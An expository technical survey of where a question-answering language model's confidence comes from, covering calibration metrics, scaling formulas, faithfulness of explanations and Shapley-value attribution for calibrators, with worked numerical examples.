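# Explaining why a calibrated question-answering model assigns the confidence it does

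## Confidence, calibration and what counts as an explanation

A question-answering (QA) model is a computer system that answers questions asked in ordinary language. Most QA models today are large language models. Users can usually also get the model's confidence in an answer, which is a number or phrase expressing how likely the answer is to be correct. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, 70% of the answers that a calibrated model gives with 70% confidence are right.

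Language models tend to be overconfident, and reinforcement learning can make their calibration worse, according to *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for training them towards self-consistency. Researchers have developed many ways to correct this, but the corrections don't explain why a model assigns a particular confidence. Suppose a calibrated model answers "Canberra" to a question about Australia's capital, with confidence 0.7. A user can learn from the model's track record how far to trust a 0.7, but not why this answer got 0.7 when another got 0.4.

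### Where the number comes from

These models are transformers, a kind of neural network that works on tokens (words or pieces of words). At each token position, the network keeps a vector of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer in turn reads from the residual stream and adds its own result back in. Within a layer, attention heads carry information from earlier positions to later ones, for instance from "Australia" in the question to the place where the answer begins. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the vector into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that sum to 1, and the model picks the next token using these probabilities. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues,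 2026) mainly studies Gemma 3 27B, a Google model whose final layer is number 61.

The most direct measure of confidence is the probability the network assigned to the answer's own tokens. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, their product is 0.36. Products shrink as answers get longer, so researchers often use the geometric mean, which here is 0.71. The text before the answer also affects the score substantially. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took fixed answers from five open models on four question sets and measured their token probabilities in different contexts. The mean score was 0.149 when the answers followed the bare question, and 0.732 when the same answers followed their original prompt, which had also asked for a probability. The ranking of the answers changed too, so no simple rescaling reconciles the two sets of scores.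 An explanation of a confidence score therefore has to specify how the score was calculated and what text came before the answer.

Another source of confidence is how often the model's answers match when it is asked the same question many times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens. In *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) drew 20 extra answers per question and defined confidence as 1 minus the share that contradicted the original answer. If 6 of the 20 contradict it, confidence is 0.7. The intuition, according to *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025), is that a confident model should give stable answers. However, a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

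Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, had models grade their own answers. They gave the model a question and a proposed answer, then asked whether the answer was (A) True or (B) False. They used the probability the model assigned to (A) as its confidence, which they called P(True). Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was typically close to 50% and poorly calibrated. Adding examples improved calibration, and larger models were better calibrated in almost all cases.

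The last source is verbal confidence, which the model states in its output as a number or a phrase such as "almost certain". It needs no access to the network's internals, so it works with commercial models that hide their token probabilities. In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023), most stated values were multiples of five between 80% and 100%, a pattern that looks like imitation of how people talk. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models of 3 to 9 billion parameters still state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage, whether they are right or wrong.

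### Measuring calibration

In symbols, a model is perfectly calibrated if P(correct | confidence = p) = p for every value p. Nobody can check that exactly with a finite number of answers, so researchers sort the answers into groups, or bins, with similar confidence, and compare average confidence with accuracy in each bin. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, with each bin weighted by its size:

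$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\bigr|$$

Here N is the number of answers, n_b is the number in bin b, and acc_b and conf_b are the accuracy and mean confidence in that bin. Suppose a model gives ten answers, five with confidence 0.9 and five with confidence 0.6, and three in each group are correct. Accuracy is 0.6 in both bins, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.3 in the 0.9 bin and zero in the 0.6 bin. Each bin holds half the answers, so ECE is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15.

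The Brier score skips the bins. It is the mean squared difference between each answer's confidence and its correctness, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}(c_i - z_i)^2$$

where c_i is the confidence in answer i and z_i its correctness. For the ten answers above it comes to 0.285.

Neither number directly measures discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The ten answers score 0.5 because those with 0.9 confidence are right as often as those with 0.6.

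If this model instead reported 0.6, its average accuracy, for every answer, its ECE would fall to zero. It would be perfectly calibrated on these ten answers, but a user would still have no idea which four are wrong. A model that gives 0.8 to each of the six right answers and 0.3 to each of the four wrong ones would be far more useful, even though its ECE is worse than the original model's.

| Confidence in the same ten answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
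|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for five, 0.6 for five | 0.15 | 0.285 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 for all ten | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 for the six right, 0.3 for the four wrong | 0.24 | 0.06 | 1 |

Something close to the middle row happens in practice. In *Revisiting Calibration for Question Answering*, Si, Min and colleagues (2022) applied temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides the model's scores by a single constant, to a system that retrieves Wikipedia passages and picks out an answer. One version of the system answered 34% of a set of Google search questions correctly, and the correction cut its ECE from 0.48 to 0.03. But in a case study on a different question set, they found that nearly all the answers, right and wrong alike, had low confidence values bunched near the average accuracy.

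Their alternative measure, MacroCE, shows the problem. It averages the shortfall from 1 over the right answers and the confidence over the wrong answers, then takes the mean of the two. A constant confidence c always scores 0.5, because the two averages are 1 − c and c. On the search questions, the system scored 0.442 before the correction and 0.444 after it. So the correction fixed the average level of confidence but didn't help users tell which answers to double-check.

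Differences in accuracy also complicate comparisons of calibration between models. If a model gives every answer the same confidence q and gets a share a of them right, its ECE is |a − q|. Two models that both report 0.95 for everything will therefore get different ECEs if one answers more questions correctly, even though they assign confidence identically. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) works through this case and then compares pairs of real models on five question sets. Pairs with a larger accuracy gap tended to have a larger apparent calibration gap (a correlation of −0.67 over 40 comparisons). When the comparison controlled for accuracy, for example by including only questions that both models got right or both got wrong, the model that had seemed better calibrated was often the worse calibrated one. An improvement in ECE after retraining may likewise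 mean that the model has learned more answers.

It is therefore hard to say which source of confidence is best. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, found that verbal confidence was better calibrated than the agreement rate among ten samples for the commercial models of the day. For GPT-4 on trivia questions, ECE was 0.024 for verbal confidence and 0.078 for agreement. Kim and Kang's open models, most of which had 7 to 9 billion parameters, had a mean ECE of 0.433 for verbal confidence and about 0.31 for token probabilities. On discrimination, verbal confidence (AUROC 0.702) did better than token probabilities read after the bare question (0.568) but worse than token probabilities read in the original prompt (0.757). In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), self-grading did better than answer likelihood for both models reported on a set of science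 questions, by a large margin for one (ECE 0.064 against 0.134) and a small margin for the other (0.339 against 0.383). These sources are different measurements, so an explanation of one may not apply to another.

### Ways of changing the number

*How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Araki and colleagues, 2021) found that UnifiedQA, a version of Google's T5 model with extra training on question answering, was poorly calibrated even though it was among the most accurate systems of its time. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.095 on one group of multiple-choice tests and 0.222 on a harder group, and most of its probabilities were close to 0 or 1. Asked which process produces oxygen and sugar, the model gave "respiration" a probability of 1.00 and "photosynthesis" 0.00, after rounding. After further training aimed at calibration, it gave photosynthesis 0.83 and respiration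 0.14. Combining several methods reduced ECE on the first group of tests to 0.044, but accuracy fell by about two points.

A calibration intervention is any change that someone makes to improve calibration, and the raw score is the model's confidence signal before that change. Interventions come in five kinds:

- A formula, such as temperature scaling, maps raw scores to new values and leaves the model alone.
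- A separate trained predictor takes the raw score together with other features, and Jiang and colleagues' version used decision trees that also saw the length of the question and how unusual its wording was.
- Further training changes the model itself, as in *ConfTuner* (2025), where the training objective favours the stated percentage closest to the true chance of being right.
- A different prompt can be enough: when Tian and colleagues asked ChatGPT for four guesses with probabilities instead of one, its ECE on science questions fell from 0.234 to 0.065.
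- A change to internal activations alters the computation as it runs, for instance by adding a chosen direction to the residual stream (steering) or by removing a component's contribution (ablation).

The first two kinds use a calibrator, which is a formula or predictor outside the model that turns the model's raw score into a calibrated confidence. The other three have no separate calibrator to inspect.

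*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tests whether CalibSFT, a further-training method for verbal confidence, also improves other measures of confidence. One measure uses the probabilities of the ten digits that could follow "0." in the stated confidence, and its AUROC rose from 0.836 to 0.877 on familiar kinds of question. Another averages the stated values over repeated answers that agree, and its ECE fell from 0.176 to 0.097. Both measures are still derived from the model's stated confidence, so these results do not show that the training changed the probabilities of the answers themselves.

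### Three questions inside "why 0.7?"

Someone who asks why "Canberra" got 0.7 could be asking what the raw score depends on. Ideally it would depend on evidence about Australia, but other things can affect it. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a reading question whose correct answer was "devoted". Their model assigned that word 0.04 and "dedicated" 0.94, so the content of the passage was not the only thing that determined the scores. For verbal confidence, Kumaran and colleagues ask whether the stated value is merely read off the answer's token probabilities or comes from a separate evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. Experiments can test these claims about what happens inside the model.

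The person could also want to know what the calibration intervention did. If a formula converted a raw score of 0.88 into 0.7, the arithmetic fully explains the conversion, but not why the raw score was 0.88. If the model was instead calibrated by further training, it outputs 0.7 directly, and only the old model produces the 0.88. A researcher then has to compare the two networks and work out which of their many differences matter for this answer.

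Explaining why answers with a score of 0.7 are right 70% of the time requires looking at a population of answers, not just a single run of the network. *Calibration Through the Lens of Interpretability* (Torabian and Urner, 2024) argues that a calibrated 0.7 is close to meaningless for a user who doesn't know which other inputs also get 0.7. Calibration means that 70% of all answers with that score are right, not that 70% of answers to similar questions are. If half of a model's 0.7 answers are about geography, where it is right 95% of the time, and half are about chemistry, where it is right 45% of the time, the model is calibrated at 0.7, but the score is 25 percentage points off its accuracy in either subject. For someone asking about Canberra, the useful explanation is that the 0.7 partly reflects the model's lower accuracy on chemistry questions.

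The population of questions can also change while the model stays the same. Kadavath and colleagues trained a model to predict, from the question alone, whether it would answer correctly. After training only on trivia questions, its predictions were very well calibrated on new trivia questions. When the task was to complete the last word of a passage, the same predictor gave uniformly low probabilities and had a Brier score of 0.431, worse than the 0.25 from always predicting 50%. Training on several tasks, including this one, reduced the Brier score to 0.108. The meaning of a confidence score therefore depends on where the questions come from, even though the network contains no record of that dependence.

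Explaining why a model is calibrated doesn't necessarily explain its confidence in a particular answer. Suppose the always-average model is right on 70% of questions, so it gives every answer a confidence of 0.7. It is calibrated because that number matches its overall accuracy. But its confidence doesn't depend on the question, so an account of how it "weighed the evidence" on Canberra would be false.

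### Faithful and plausible explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes the plausibility of an explanation, or how convincing people find it, from its faithfulness, or how accurately it reflects the process behind the model's output. An explanation of a model's confidence is faithful to the degree that it matches the computation that produced the confidence score. For example, "The model was unsure because the question is ambiguous" is plausible whenever the question is ambiguous, but faithful only if the ambiguity lowered the score.

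Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgements of an explanation's quality measure only its plausibility, which rules out a lot of evaluation practice. People can't judge whether an explanation is accurate, because if they already knew how the model worked, they would not need the explanation. Checking whether explanations improve users' performance doesn't test accuracy either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though every highlight would misrepresent what the model used.

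Plausibility and faithfulness may well go together to some extent. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) used GPT-4o to score the plausibility of models' written explanations, and measured their faithfulness separately by intervening on the models' activations. The two scores were positively correlated across models. However, the paper notes that its sample was small, and a trend across models gives little assurance that any one plausible explanation is faithful.

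Jacovi and Goldberg argue that we should ask how faithful an explanation method is, and for which models, tasks and inputs, rather than treat faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation is shorter than the computation it describes, so it leaves things out, and a determined critic can always find an input where the omission matters. Their approach seems right for explaining confidence too. An account that captures most of what changes a confidence score on trivia questions is useful even if it fails on arithmetic.

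Much of the literature on confidence uses "faithful" in a different sense. Yona and colleagues call a response faithful if its wording matches the model's tendency to agree with itself across samples. Their score is 1 minus the average gap between how decisive an assertion sounds and the agreement-based confidence in it. On the version they use to compare models, a model that always answers decisively gets 0.5. The best result they found was 0.70, from Google's Gemini Ultra with a prompt to hedge when uncertain. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) trains models towards the same goal. *MetaFaith* (2025) also uses the word this way, but reports agreement with accuracy separately, through ECE and the Brier score. *ConfTuner* uses the word even for plain calibration.

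A model can be faithful in Yona and colleagues' sense and still explain its confidence badly. Suppose it is asked for Australia's capital, answers "Canberra" in 14 of 20 samples and reports 70% confidence, which matches its behaviour. If a user then asks why, and the model writes that it is thinking of Sydney's larger population, that explanation may be unrelated to what produced the 70%.

Researchers who study the internals of networks use "faithful" in another sense. They pick out a subcircuit, a small set of attention heads and MLP blocks, ablate everything else, and call the subcircuit faithful if it still reproduces the full network's behaviour. This is closer to Jacovi and Goldberg's meaning because it at least concerns computation. But the test shows only that the subcircuit is sufficient for the behaviour. The full network may have more than one way to compute the same confidence,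 so the test does not establish that it used this one.

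## What the calibration formula itself explains

When a formula turns a raw score into a confidence, the arithmetic fully explains that one step. Three formulas are common, and each lets us make different exact statements about a single confidence.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides every logit by one positive number T, the temperature, before the softmax. If the possible answers have logits z_1 to z_K, answer i gets the probability

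$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose three possible answers have logits of 4, 2 and 1. At T = 1, which leaves the logits unchanged, the top answer gets a probability of 0.844. At T = 2, the logits become 2, 1 and 0.5, and the same answer gets 0.629.

Under the formula, the log odds between any two answers equal the difference between their logits, divided by T. In the example, the odds of the top answer against the runner-up are e² (about 7.4) before scaling and e (about 2.7) after. The formula also lets us calculate exactly what would have happened with other logits. At T = 2, raising the top logit by 1 would multiply the top answer's odds against each rival by about 1.65.

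However, T is the same for every question. It is chosen from the model's record on other questions, so nothing about this one went into the correction. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026), for instance, tries 311 temperatures between 0.1 and 50 on a few hundred development questions and keeps the one that gives the recorded answers the highest likelihood. A full account of the 0.629 therefore includes successes and failures on questions the user never asked. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), temperature scaling, which uses only this one constant, beat more flexible formulas on image tasks and did about as well as they did on text.

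Dividing by a positive number keeps the logits in order, so the model's chosen answer never changes. The order of confidences between questions can change, though, as it does for these two:

| Question | Logits | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 1, −5 | 0.881 | 0.632 |
| B | 3, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.892 | 0.560 |

The top answer to question A has one close rival and one very weak one, while the top answer to B has two middling rivals. A higher temperature gives weak rivals a larger share of the probability, and B has two that gain, so confidence in B's top answer falls below confidence in A's at a temperature of about 1.16. When each question has only two possible answers, confidence depends on a single gap between their scores, so changing the temperature can't change which question has the higher confidence.

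*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) derives the same effect but predicts that it will matter for very few inputs, namely those whose confidences tie exactly at the fitted temperature. This seems to be an underestimate, because a pair that ties at some temperature between 1 and the fitted value has normally swapped order by the time T reaches the fitted value, and nothing in the formula makes such pairs rare. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) tunes T to improve the ranking instead of calibration, which would achieve nothing if T couldn't change the ranking. So "the model is surer of B than of A" can be true before scaling and false afterwards, with no change in the network.

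### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

Platt scaling works on a single raw score z and has two constants, a and b, which researchers fit on held-out data. As *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) gives it, the calibrated confidence is

$$p = \sigma(az + b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(az+b)}}$$

The raw confidence of 0.88 that the formula turned into 0.70 has log-odds of ln(0.88/0.12), or 1.99. Multiplying by a = 0.5 and adding b = −0.15 gives new log-odds of 0.845, which correspond to a confidence of 0.70. Most of the drop comes from halving the log-odds, which lowers the confidence from 0.88 to 0.73, and adding b lowers it to 0.70.

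Platt scaling is also kind to attributions. Suppose the raw score is a sum: a baseline of 0.49, plus 1.2 because the retrieved passages agree, plus 0.3 because the question is short. Multiplying by a and adding b gives

$$az + b = (0.5 \times 0.49 - 0.15) + 0.5 \times 1.2 + 0.5 \times 0.3$$

The contributions become 0.6 and 0.15, and b becomes part of the baseline. Both contributions shrink by the same factor, so passage agreement still counts four times as much as question length. The same is true of Shapley values, which divide an output among inputs, if the output they divide is the log-odds.

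The number of percentage points each factor adds depends on the order in which we count the factors, because the S-shaped function σ is steeper in some places than in others. The shortness of the question adds 3.2 points if we count it after the agreement of the passages and 3.7 if we count it before. Anyone who reports that "question length added 3 points" has to specify how they handled the order.

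Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher raw score should never get a lower confidence. It finds the non-decreasing step function f that minimises

$$\sum_i \bigl(f(s_i) - y_i\bigr)^2$$

where s_i is the raw score of calibration answer i, and y_i is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose five calibration answers have raw scores of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and the ones at 0.5 and 0.7 are wrong. The answer at 0.6 is right and the one at 0.7 is wrong, which violates the expected order, so the method puts both on one step at 0.5. The answer at 0.5 gets 0, and the top two get 1.

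Isotonic regression fits a step function, and the height of each step is the share of calibration answers on it that were right. A confidence of 0.7 therefore means that 70% of the answers on that step were right, and a system could list them all for the user, right and wrong. The other two formulas don't allow an explanation this concrete.

Isotonic regression breaks any attribution method that relies on gradients. These methods measure how much the output would change if an input changed very slightly, and the chain rule multiplies the input's effect on the raw score by the slope of the calibrator. Isotonic regression produces a step function, whose slope is zero on each step and undefined at the jumps. A gradient method therefore assigns every input zero importance almost everywhere, even for an answer with a raw score of 0.7 whose confidence would have doubled at a score of 0.8. Methods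 that make larger changes to the input can still detect the jump.

### Which other answers got 0.7?

Torabian and Urner complain that a calibrated value means little to users who don't know which other inputs share it, and their complaint applies to all these formulas. They call the set of inputs that receive the same value a cell, and they want cells that a user can recognise and keep track of. They also want the values to be monotonic, meaning that an input with a higher value has at least as high a probability of the outcome. People may get more from seeing that one case scored 0.57 and another 0.89 than from either number alone, but the comparison is only valid if the values are monotonic. Monotonicity can easily fail, as with questions A and B, where at least one of the two orderings must be wrong if their true probabilities differ.

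Their proofs show that calibration alone guarantees little. Merging two cells and averaging their scores never increases calibration error and can reduce it, because errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose a model gives 0.8 to half its answers and 0.6 to the other half, and is right 70% of the time in both halves. Merging the halves at 0.7 cuts the error from 0.1 to zero. Even a model that is both calibrated and as accurate as possible can give individual inputs the wrong probability. Only calibration together with strict monotonicity guarantees that every probability is right.

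As a remedy, they propose a decision tree, which sorts inputs by a series of simple tests on their features and gives every input in the same leaf the same probability. The leaves are the cells, and the tests leading to a leaf describe the inputs in it. They compared the tree with Platt scaling and isotonic regression, both applied to a support vector machine (an older kind of classifier), and with probability calibration trees, another tree-based method whose scores vary within a leaf. The data were 36 tables of features such as credit records and medical measurements, not questions in ordinary language. The table below counts the datasets on which each method did best, with a tie counted for each tied method.

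| Method | Squared error | Ranking (AUROC) | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 21 | 27 | 7 |
| Isotonic regression | 25 | 28 | 14 |
| Probability calibration tree | 31 | 32 | 26 |
| Decision tree | 24 | 19 | 21 |

The simple tree did well on calibration and squared error but worse on ranking, which makes sense because it can't rank two inputs in the same leaf. It also won on all 36 datasets by a measure that Torabian and Urner introduce, the average distance between individual scores and the share of positive cases in their bin. I would put little weight on that win because the bins were the trees' own leaves, so the measure penalised the probability calibration tree for varying its scores within a leaf, which the simple tree never does. They reported no values on this measure for the other two methods. They also count isotonic regression among the methods with infinitely many possible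 scores, but it fits a step function to finite data, so it has finitely many. The real problem with isotonic regression is that its cells are ranges of the raw score, from which a user can't learn anything about the kind of question.

A calibrated 0.7 is meaningful to someone setting a policy, even without a view of the cell. A company that sends every answer below 0.8 to a human reviewer can use calibration to estimate how many errors get through without knowing which questions share a score, provided the questions keep coming from the same source. The argument that the score is meaningless without a view of the cell is much stronger for a person with one question. "Canberra" is right, so the only true probability for that exact question and answer is 1. A 0.7 can only describe a group the question belongs to, and a user who can't identify the group can't judge whether it is relevant.

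A decision tree shows the user the group, but the group may still be a poor one. A leaf for "short questions that name a country" could mix questions about capital cities, which the model usually answers correctly, with questions about election dates, which it often gets wrong. The user could at least see this and object. To build such a tree for question answering, a researcher would first have to find question features that people understand and that predict errors.

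### When scaling makes every confidence similar

Merging every cell into one gives the always-average model again. In *Re-Examining Calibration*, the final version of their study of temperature scaling in question answering, Si, Min and colleagues (2022) gave every answer the same confidence, equal to the model's average accuracy on development questions. On the Google search questions, this constant had an ECE of 0.020, compared with 0.047 for temperature scaling. On HotpotQA, a set of questions unlike those used for tuning, the ECEs were 0.113 and 0.137. After temperature scaling, every confidence on HotpotQA was between 0.1 and 0.5.

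Part of the reason may be how they chose the temperature, T. It is usually tuned to maximise likelihood, but their system picks from a list of text spans that can contain several correct answers or none, so they tuned T to minimise ECE instead. Minimising ECE gives little incentive to assign right answers higher confidence than wrong ones.

Si and colleagues give the example of a model asked who sang "You'll Be a Woman Soon" in *Pulp Fiction*. The model answered Neil Diamond, who recorded the original, but the film used a cover by Urge Overkill. Its confidence was 0.93 before scaling and 0.58 after. The formula fully explains the drop, but it would have done the same to a right answer with the same logits. Si and colleagues' method, ConsCal, compares an answer with those of copies of the model saved at five stages of training, and assigns a confidence of 1 if enough of them agree and 0 otherwise.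 Neil Diamond got 0 because earlier copies had answered Urge Overkill, and this late change in the model's answer is at least a reason specific to the question.

Temperature scaling can squeeze verbal confidence in the same way. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) treats a stated confidence c as a choice between "correct" and "incorrect", which gives the scaled value

$$c' = \frac{c^{1/T}}{c^{1/T} + (1-c)^{1/T}}$$

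For a model trained with reinforcement learning, the best temperature on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, was about 47.9. At that temperature, a stated confidence of 90% becomes 51%, and the model's full range of stated confidences, from 50% to 100%, shrinks to between 50% and 62%. The scaling doesn't change how the answers rank by confidence, so it didn't help decide which ones to withhold.

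Scaling also didn't destroy any information about the ranking. A user who knows that this model's scale runs from 0.50 to 0.62 can treat a 0.60 as a strong signal. Si and colleagues' user study suggests that people can still use scaled values. Twenty people, five in each of four conditions, judged whether the model's answers to 100 search questions were right. Their F1 score, which combines the share of right answers they accepted with the share of accepted answers that were right, was 0.46 without any confidence, 0.48 with raw confidence, 0.54 with temperature-scaled confidence and 0.58 with ConsCal. The groups were small, but the result is some evidence against both the claim that scaled confidences are useless and the claim that users need to see the cells.

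The effect of temperature scaling also depends on where in the computation it is applied. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) applies the temperature to the token probabilities before computing confidence in the meaning of the answer. With this method, accuracy on three question sets rose faster as the system rejected its least confident answers. Changing the temperature at every token alters how probability spreads over different wordings and meanings, so neither the final confidence nor its explanation is a simple rescaling of the original.

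### Explanations change when the scale changes

A formula that changes the confidence can also change how that confidence is attributed to the input. In *Calibrate to Interpret*, Scafarto, Posocco and Bonnefoy (2022) tested this on image classifiers. Before and after calibrating each classifier with temperature scaling or a more flexible formula, they made saliency maps, which mark the pixels that contributed most to the predicted class's score. For one network, temperature scaling reduced ECE from 0.20 to 0.04.

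All four attribution methods produced different maps after calibration. The changes were large for the two methods that cover or blur parts of the image and measure the effect on the score, and small for the two that use gradients. The mathematics of temperature scaling explains much of this. With two classes, scaling multiplies the gradient for every pixel of an image by the same number, so the map looks identical once its brightness is normalised. With more classes, the gradients of the other classes are also reweighted, so the map changes somewhat. Meaningful Perturbation, the method that changed most, searches for a small, smooth mask that lowers the score as far as possible. Scaling changes the weight of the score relative to the penalties for a large or ragged mask, so the search can select different pixels.

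Scafarto and colleagues then deleted pixels in order of their supposed importance and measured how quickly the score fell relative to its starting value. For the two covering methods, the score fell faster with maps of the calibrated classifier. When they varied the temperature for Meaningful Perturbation, the score fell fastest near the calibrated setting. They recommend calibrating a model before interpreting it, but acknowledge that the deletion test seems to favour methods that highlight whole regions over those that pick out fine detail.

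Temperature scaling didn't change the network or its chosen class, so the new map can't have uncovered a different computation inside the network. It explains the calibrated score instead of the raw one. Someone who wants to know why a model reported 0.7 should compute the attribution on the calibrated score, and shouldn't present it as an explanation of the raw score. It is still unclear whether the practical benefit carries over from images to question answering.

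### Why pretrained models are calibrated over meanings

Some models need no calibration formula. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) studied base models, which are trained only to predict the next token of text. They sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped them by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as the same answer. They measured confidence as the share of samples in the largest group. It isn't obvious why this confidence should match accuracy, since the models aren't explicitly trained to group answers by meaning.

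Their explanation starts from the training loss, which is the negative log of the probability the model gives to the actual text. Suppose that on some set of questions the model puts 70% of its probability on one meaning, and that meaning is right only 60% of the time. Lowering the probability of every wording of that meaning, until they total 60%, would reduce the average loss by

$$0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.7} + 0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.3} \approx 0.023$$

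Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings if and only if no adjustment of this kind, based only on its confidence level, would lower its loss. A miscalibrated model can therefore lower its loss through such an adjustment.

The rest of the argument is less secure. It assumes that pretraining finds any improvement that is easy for the model to learn. It also assumes that this improvement is easy to learn only if the model can tell, before it writes anything, how its answers will be distributed over meanings, because the model writes one token at a time and would have to start adjusting at the first token. For both steps, the paper proves only weaker, related claims.

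The theory predicts that base models are calibrated when they answer directly. It doesn't predict calibration after reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers instead of matching the distribution of text. It also doesn't predict calibration when a model reasons step by step (chain of thought), because the model often can't predict its answer before it has done the reasoning.

In more than 650 experiments on trivia and mathematics, with models of 0.5 to about 70 billion parameters, nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, whatever their size. Many models with further training were overconfident. In one family, a version trained on preferences between answers was much worse calibrated than the base model, while a version trained to imitate example answers was not. Chain of thought unexpectedly made even base models underconfident on mathematics, because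 the most common answer was almost always right but the samples agreed on it only weakly. For example, if 28 of 50 samples agree, the confidence is only 0.56, though the answer is nearly certain to be correct.

The failures are weaker evidence than the successes because the theory predicts only that calibration can break in those cases, so a model that stayed calibrated wouldn't have contradicted it. A more demanding test used base models of five sizes from the Qwen2.5 family on school mathematics. Nakkiran and colleagues gave each model a small trainable add-on that had to predict the distribution of the model's own answers from the question alone. When the add-on's predictions were closer to that distribution, the model was better calibrated. Predicting calibration this way doesn't require the correct answers, which makes the match more impressive, though the test covers one family of models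 and one set of questions.

Even if the theory is right, it explains why answers with a confidence of 0.7 are right 70% of the time, but not why "Canberra" gets that confidence. The adjustments in the proof treat all questions with the same confidence alike. The add-on shows that a model can learn to predict its own answers with a little extra training, but not that it makes such a prediction when it answers a question.

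## Attributing a calibrator's confidence to its inputs

Platt scaling always gives two answers with the same raw score the same confidence, but a trained calibrator can give them different confidences because it also uses features such as the length of the passage the QA model read. We can then ask how much each feature contributed to a confidence of, say, 0.7.

### Calibrators with a few readable features

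*Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (Kamath, Jia and Liang, 2020) describes a calibrator that much of the later work builds on. The QA model was BERT, which is small by current standards. It was trained on SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages, and tested on an even mixture of SQuAD and a less familiar dataset, such as trivia or news questions. Its probabilities were misleading on this mixture. Top answers with a probability of 0.6 were right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and about 45% of the time on the unfamiliar questions.

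Kamath and colleagues trained the calibrator to predict whether the QA model was right, using SQuAD questions and questions from a third dataset. The calibrator was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Its seven inputs were the length of the passage, the length of the answer and the QA model's five highest answer probabilities. The system then withheld the answers with the lowest confidence. It could answer 56% of the questions at 80% accuracy, compared with 48% when it relied on the top probability alone.

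To find out which features mattered, they removed some and measured the effect:

| Features removed | Questions answered at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 56.1% |
| Answer length | 55.7% |
| Top probability | 55.5% |
| Second to fifth probabilities | 54.3% |
| Passage length | 51.7% |
| All five probabilities | 24.6% |

Removing the top probability reduced performance by only 0.6 points, but removing all five probabilities reduced it by 31.5. The probabilities carry overlapping information, so the other four can largely replace the top one. Removing one feature at a time can therefore make an important feature look useless.

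Passage length mattered more than the top probability did by itself. Kamath and colleagues suggest that length matters because longer passages contain more possible answers and because passage length differs greatly between datasets. If the second reason is right, the calibrator partly uses length to detect which dataset a question came from. "Confidence is low because the passage is long" would then mean that the question resembles a group of questions the model often gets wrong, whether or not the length made this question harder.

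### Dividing one confidence between features

The removal experiment measures how useful a feature is across thousands of answers. To explain the confidence in a single answer, researchers often use Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a payoff fairly among the players.

Suppose a calibrator gives an answer a confidence of 0.85. Feature A is the QA model's high top probability, and feature B is the short passage. The confidence would be 0.50 with neither feature, 0.65 with A alone and 0.60 with B alone. The credit for each feature depends on which one we add first, so the Shapley value averages over both orders:

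| Order | Added by A | Added by B |
|---|---|---|
| A first | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| B first | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.20 | 0.15 |

The two Shapley values add up to 0.35, the difference between 0.50 and 0.85. If we instead removed each feature separately from the full set, A would get 0.25 and B would get 0.20, for a total of 0.45. That method double-counts the 0.10 of confidence that appears only when both features are present, while the Shapley values split it equally between A and B.

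For a set D of d features, the Shapley value of feature j is

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where v(S) is the confidence when only the features in S are available. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which the features in S come before j and the rest come after. Seven features have only 128 subsets, so a computer can work through them all. The number of subsets doubles with each extra feature, so larger calibrators need approximations.

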